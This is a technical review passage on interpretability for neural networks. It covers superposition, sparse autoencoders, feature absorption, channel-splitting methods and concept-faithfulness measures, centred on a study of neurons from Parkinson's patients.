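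Other researchers question whether features are single directions at all. Fel and colleagues captured more than 88 percent of the variation in DINOv2's 768-dimensional activations with a dictionary of 32,000 directions, eight of them active for each image patch. The Welch bound would allow every overlap among that many directions to be as small as about 0.04, but the learned directions had many more large overlaps than a nearly perpendicular arrangement would have. Some pairs pointed in almost opposite directions and seemed to be the two ends of one scale. However, the researchers required each direction to be a mixture of real activations, which may have brought the directions closer together.

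Fel and colleagues propose that DINOv2 describes a patch by its nearness to several landmarks. For example, a patch could be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures, and its activation would be the sum of these placements. A feature would then be a bounded region instead of a direction that can extend indefinitely. They base this partly on attention, where each head outputs a weighted average and the model adds these outputs together. They present the idea as a hypothesis with some supporting signs.

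*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) tests another alternative, in which a feature can occupy a small block of dimensions. The study trained 288 dictionaries on activations from DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, with blocks of 1 to 32 dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that low-dimensional blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did. However, *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), a study of vision-language models, still assumes the simpler picture of nearly perpendicular directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

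A heatmap can't identify the feature under any of these accounts, because it has only one number for each position. Which account is right matters more for methods that try to separate features first, such as sparse autoencoders, which usually look for single directions.

Whether overlap between features should be removed depends on why they overlap. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overlap that only saves space from overlap that reflects a real relationship. Features for marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions because they rarely appear together. The days of the week might share a plane because their positions around a circle represent their order, and splitting them into seven independent directions would discard that order.

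Claflin (2025), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that overlap also encodes how concepts combine. The evidence comes from one language model, where adding components meant to capture these combinations to a sparse autoencoder reduced reconstruction error by 23 percent. However, 95.5 percent of the correction came from a linear part, which could simply have found features that the autoencoder had missed.

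## Separating the features before explaining

A heatmap can't show which feature in a shared channel produced the heat, so researchers have tried to separate the features inside the network first and give each its own heatmap. These heatmaps would show which feature mattered at a given place, but only if the separated features are the ones the network uses. There is much less evidence for that than for the features being easy to recognise.

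### Neurons from patients with Parkinson's disease

Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, argue for separating features using microscope images of neurons. They grew the neurons from stem cells derived from healthy people and from patients with one of three inherited forms of Parkinson's disease. They used fluorescent dyes to mark the nuclei, the mitochondria (which supply energy) and the lysosomes (which break down waste), then trained a convolutional network on more than 100,000 of these images to tell the four groups apart.

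The network keeps a 64 by 64 grid of cells for a 128 by 128 pixel image, so its maps are much finer than a typical Grad-CAM map. Its later layers have 512 channels. Contrastive training pushed the network towards similar outputs for images from the same group and different outputs for images from different groups. The network therefore produces a list of numbers rather than a diagnosis. To get a diagnosis, Park and colleagues froze the network and trained a single linear layer, called a linear probe, on its output. The probe classified 90.31 percent of test images correctly.

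Some channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes. Park and colleagues rightly argue that this undermines Grad-CAM, as it did with fur and wheels. However, they only give examples of shared channels and do not measure how often Grad-CAM's explanations of this network are misleading.

### How the sparse autoencoder works

Their remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the activations of the first. At each grid cell it takes the activation vector $a$, here 512 numbers, and rebuilds it from a much larger set of units:

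$$\hat a = b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Each unit $k$ has a fixed direction $d_k$ of length one and a strength $z_k \ge 0$, and $b$ is a constant. If only a few units can be active at a time, each will hopefully come to represent a single feature.

In the version Park and colleagues use, every unit computes a gate value $g_k$ and a possible strength from the activation. The unit is active only if its gate value is positive. Training minimises the loss

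$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(g_k) + \alpha\,\lVert a-\hat a_{\text{aux}}\rVert^2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on open gates, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer units active. It applies to the gates because a penalty on the strengths would make every active feature look weaker than it is. The last term, which has a small weight of $\alpha = 0.03125$, trains units that would otherwise never become active and so never improve. It takes the 32 strongest units whose gates are closed, rebuilds the activation from them alone as $\hat a_{\text{aux}}$, and trains them to make that reconstruction more accurate.

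This loss doesn't use the four groups of people or the network's output, so it doesn't favor features that decide the diagnosis over features that vary a lot but have no influence on the output.

Park and colleagues trained several versions, with these results among others:

| Model | Units | $\lambda$ | Units active per cell | Variance unexplained | Probe accuracy | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
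| Original network | 512 | – | – | – | 90.31% | – |
| Small stand-in | 600 | 50 | 4.9 | 34% | 89.24% | 0.160 |
| Autoencoder | 4,096 | 200 | 13.2 | 24% | 89.52% | 0.099 |
| Autoencoder used for interpretation | 4,096 | 3,200 | 2.9 | 72% | 88.23% | 0.052 |
| Larger autoencoder | 8,192 | 800 | 9.8 | 30% | 89.91% | 0.104 |

The last column gives the average inner product between unit directions. Nobody knows the directions of the original network's features, so a small autoencoder with a weak penalty stands in for them. Park and colleagues take the fall from 0.160 to 0.052 as a sign that the features have been separated. But random directions in 512 dimensions would have an average absolute inner product of only about 0.035, so a low value doesn't show that the directions match real features.

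### High accuracy with most of the variance missing

The autoencoder used for interpretation leaves 72 percent of the variance unexplained, meaning its squared reconstruction error is 72 percent of the total variation in the activations. The weaker penalty of 200 would have left only 24 percent unexplained with the same number of units, but about 13 units would have been active in each cell instead of 3.

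The missing part may still matter despite the accuracy of 88.23 percent. That accuracy comes from a new linear probe, which Park and colleagues trained on each unit's average strength over the image. This probe only has to tell four groups apart, and a small part of the activations may be enough for that. Suppose the groups differ both in the shape of their nuclei and in how their mitochondria cluster, and the autoencoder captures only the nuclei. The new probe could then be accurate even if the original probe had relied on the mitochondria.

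The missing variance also matters for heatmaps. The heat that position-wise gradients give a cell is the product of the gradient $\gamma$ and the activation $a$. Leaving aside the normalisation of the activations, the autoencoder splits this heat into

$$\gamma\cdot a = \sum_k z_k\,(\gamma\cdot d_k) + \gamma\cdot b + \gamma\cdot(a-\hat a)$$

Each term in the sum except the last is the heat from one unit. In the earlier example where fur and a wheel share a position, a perfect autoencoder would split the heat of 1.5 into 1 for the fur and 0.5 for the wheel. The last term is heat that belongs to no unit. It could be small even when the unexplained variance is large, because the output may hardly respond to the part the autoencoder misses. It could also contain most of the heat. Park and colleagues do not report this term, so we can't yet claim that their units recover the network's own reasoning.

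They also do not report switching off a unit to check whether the diagnosis changes. They show that people can recognise structures such as the nuclear envelope in the units' maps, and that synthetic images designed to strongly activate a unit contain similar structures. They also found more maps specific to a disease group among the units than among the channels, which is partly to be expected because there are eight times as many units.

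Their best evidence concerns cell death. The network never saw the dye that marks dead cells, but its activations still partly predicted how many cells in an image were dying. For neurons with one of the mutations, the share of variation predicted was 0.288 using the network's channels and 0.345 using the larger autoencoder. Separating the features evidently made some biological information easier to extract. This is useful for studying cells, but it doesn't show what the network used to tell the groups apart.

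Park and colleagues say their approach removes the need to explain the network after training. But they trained the autoencoder after the network, and another training run might have produced different units. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compared three runs of an autoencoder designed to be stable, trained on the same data from DINOv2. The matched directions were 86.85 percent similar on average.

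### Units that match a feature but never respond

Researchers often count a feature as recovered if some unit's direction points almost the same way as the feature's. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether units that match in this way also have the expected effect. Bal used a small artificial network that compressed 32 features, each absent 95 percent of the time, into 8 dimensions. The network dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22 well, so Bal knew the correct directions.

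Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 units that keep only the $k$ strongest units active. One had $k=4$ and recovered the features well, while the other had $k=13$ and was deliberately poor. For each feature, Bal found the unit with the closest direction, presented the feature alone, and set the unit to zero. The effect was measured by

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{fall in the feature's own output}}{\text{average change in the other outputs}}$$

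With the good autoencoder the median was 168.8, so removing a unit mostly affected the right feature. With the poor one it was 0, because 17 of the 22 matched units never became active when their feature was present. The paper's summary overstates this result by reporting the failure for up to 77 percent of features that met the usual standard for recovery, a cosine of at least 0.90. The 77 percent is 17 of all 22 closest matches, and only one of those 17 inactive units met the standard.

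A second run with stricter control over the computation gives a fairer estimate. The good autoencoder recovered all 22 features, but 2 of the matched units never responded. The poor one recovered 18, and 3 of its matched units never responded. The 2 unresponsive units in the good autoencoder matched their features with cosines above 0.999, so even an almost perfect match in direction didn't guarantee a response.

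The cause is easiest to see in the earlier network that stores two features in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A unit that lies along this axis responds when $h$ is positive, so it detects the first feature and stays silent for the second. But researchers usually ignore the sign when they compare directions, so the unit counts as a perfect match for both. Bal found that this arrangement explained both silent matches in the good autoencoder.

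Forcing one of these silent units to be active with the correct sign still changed the right feature's output, with a specificity of 310. A unit that is useless for detecting a feature can therefore still control it effectively. A heatmap of such a unit's activity would be blank where the feature is present.

Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for the language model GPT-2. The feature directions in a real model aren't known, so Bal estimated them from example sentences and lowered the threshold for a match to a cosine of 0.5. Only 7 concepts had a matching unit, and one of those units never responded. A single unit was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in large models, and the artificial network is much simpler than an image classifier. The experiments do show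 that a match in direction needs a further test.

### Feature absorption

The sparsity penalty can also stop a unit from responding when it should. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves this can happen when one feature always occurs with a more general one. For example, every dalmatian is also a dog. Suppose the network represents "dog" and "dalmatian spots" by perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length one. The activation for a dalmatian is then $f_1+f_2$, and an autoencoder with one unit per feature needs two active units with a total strength of 2 to represent it.

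A sparser solution points the second unit along $f_1+f_2$. Its direction must have length one, so its strength is $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. The "dog" unit can then stay off. The reconstruction is still perfect, and a penalty on total strength falls from 2 to 1.41. The "dog" unit now responds to every dog except dalmatians. If its heatmap is blank on a dalmatian, a user may conclude that the network failed to detect a dog.

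According to Bal, researchers have found absorption in autoencoders for large language models and could not remove it by changing the number of units or the sparsity. Something similar could affect the neuron images. Park and colleagues describe some units that respond to mitochondria and others that respond to mitochondria next to lysosomes. A general mitochondria unit could stay inactive where a more specific one is active. They did not test for this, and the version they interpret has the strongest sparsity penalty of those they report.

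### Checking whether concepts add up to the output

A different test asks whether the separated features, together with their stated importance, reproduce the model's output. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, use a simple sum for this. If $c_{ik}$ is the strength of concept $k$ for class $i$, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is its importance, the explanation predicts the class score

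$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,c_{ik}$$

They apply the test at the final layer, where the model computes a weighted sum. They avoid more complicated formulas because these can reproduce the model's probabilities even from a poor explanation, making it look faithful. To calculate the error, they convert the explanation's scores to probabilities, add up the absolute differences from the model's probabilities, and halve the total. If the model gives "husky" 0.8 and "wolf" 0.2, and the explanation gives 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.2.

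To check the measure, they started with a perfect explanation, the final layer's own weights, and then randomized parts of it. The error was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importance values, and 0.883 when the concepts were random too. An older measure gave a perfect score even with random importance values, because it didn't use them. On another measure, agreement with the model's top class was 9 percent for the perfect explanation and 98 percent for the fully random one.

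They then compared seven concept methods on a ResNet-50 that recognises objects, using five concepts per class. These are the results for five of them:

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the model | Correlation of class rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
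| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |

The sparse autoencoder did best, but it assigned almost a fifth of the probability to the wrong classes. The first four methods agree with the model's top class almost every time, yet their errors range from 0.195 to 0.628, so matching the top class is weak evidence of faithfulness. The probe accuracy in the neuron study is even weaker evidence, because it measures agreement with the true group rather than with the network.

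The results also qualify the earlier deletion and insertion results for HU-MCD, the method built on SAM segments. Kumar and Ahuja found it more faithful than MCD when both used few concepts, but less faithful when they used more.

No method came close to perfect on every task. On a model that estimates age from a face, the sparse autoencoder's predictions were off by 3.67 years on average. However, five concepts per class is a severe limit. The measure also works only at the final layer, so it can't assess the neuron study's autoencoder, which uses an earlier layer.

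### Splitting a channel without losing anything

Some researchers avoid reconstruction error by dividing the existing channels. If a channel responds to both fur and wheels, the two features probably reach it through different channels of the previous layer. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) takes the 100 images that activate a channel most, calculates how much each channel in the previous layer contributed, and groups images with similar contributions. Each group represents a "virtual" channel, and a new image is assigned to the group it resembles most.

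In ResNet-50, this separated images of lipstick from images of boars that had activated the same channel. The groups were also more distinct, measured by CLIP image similarity, than groups based on the layer's activations. The method leaves the network unchanged, so the network loses no accuracy. But the user chooses the number of groups in advance, and a channel with only one feature still gets split. The virtual channels also don't exist in the network, so a tester can't switch one off directly.

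Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, build real channels instead. They make two copies of the original channel and remove from each the connections that mainly serve the other feature. Both copies retain the connections that serve neither feature in particular, so a third channel computes this shared part and the network subtracts it once. Suppose fur connections contribute 0.4 to the original channel, wheel connections 0.3 and shared connections 0.1:

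$$\underbrace{(0.4+0.1)}_{\text{fur}} + \underbrace{(0.3+0.1)}_{\text{wheel}} - \underbrace{0.1}_{\text{shared}} = 0.8$$

The total is the same as before, but fur and wheels now have separate channels, so each can have its own heatmap. One channel in ResNet-50 responded to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. After the split, each new channel responded strongly to one and barely to the other. Across all the split channels, the new channel for the feature in the picture averaged 114 or 125 percent of the original activation, depending on the feature, while the other new channel averaged −9 or −21 percent.

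Hesse and colleagues tested the method only on the next-to-last layer, and only with pairs of features that belong to different labelled classes. The method also works only if the features arrive through different connections. If fur and wheels already share channels in the previous layer, they may not separate cleanly.

DUNE, a later method, needs no labels and can split a channel into more than two parts. It divides each connection's weight among the parts so that the parts always add up to the original channel. Bağcı and colleagues tested it on DINOv2, which classified 84.3 percent of images correctly without DUNE and 84.29 percent with it. With most of the autoencoders they tested, accuracy fell to between 77.6 and 82.9 percent. DUNE also had the best scores on two measures of how consistently each unit represents one concept, though another method did better when language models judged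 the units.

The exact sum shows that nothing was lost, but it isn't evidence that the split is right, because dividing the weights at random would also preserve the sum. Later layers receive only the combined value. In the example, this channel gives them 0.8, as it would if fur alone had produced that value. They may use other channels to tell the two cases apart, but the split alone doesn't show whether they do.

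Bağcı and colleagues have some evidence that the separated parts affect the output. They split units in a captioning model and found the parts that most supported the answer "yes" to a question such as whether an image contained a cake. Suppressing those parts removed the cake from the caption and preserved more of the other content than altering the original units did. It also did better than four autoencoders at several levels of removal. The neuron study lacks this kind of evidence, although it used a different kind of model.

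### Models with separate concepts from the start

Another option is to train a model that must decide through separate concepts. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2021) describes a model whose concepts alone can predict the label. In the published examples, setting the most important concept to zero changed the prediction. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues also build concept explanations into the model in *FaCT*. They criticise methods applied after training for assuming, for example, that each concept belongs to one class or covers only a small area.

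In such a model, a concept's contribution to the decision can be part of the calculation, so users don't have to infer it afterwards. People can still give the concept the wrong name. If every training image of a wheel also shows a road, the "wheel" concept may detect roads instead.

According to Kumar and Ahuja, models of this kind are often less accurate because their structure limits what they can compute. Like *Sum-of-Parts*, they also can't explain an existing classifier, and the layers that compute the concepts may be as hard to understand as before.

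### What would show that a network uses a unit

For the neuron images, a tester could start by checking that a unit for clustered mitochondria responds whenever they are present, including in images that activate it only weakly. This would catch silent matches and might reveal absorption. The next step would be to remove the unit's contribution from the activation in every cell:

$$a' = a - z_k d_k$$

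This leaves the unexplained 72 percent in place, whereas replacing the whole activation with its reconstruction would remove it. The tester would then run the rest of the network and the original probe without retraining either. If the unit matters for recognising one form of Parkinson's disease, the score for that group should fall more than it does after an equally large change in a random direction. Adding the unit's direction to the activations of other images should raise the score. Editing the mitochondria in the image should also change both the unit and the score as predicted.

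None of these steps is conclusive by itself. Kumar and Ahuja warn that setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and that the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces. Small changes and comparisons with natural images would reduce this risk.

Removing a unit may also have no effect even when the network uses it, because other units can compensate. Ivanov and colleagues cite a study of a language model in which researchers had to remove 2,538 autoencoder features to change whether the model refused requests. Suppressing some features activated "backup" features. A tester who removes one unit at a time could miss this kind of mechanism, so testers need to test groups of related units together.
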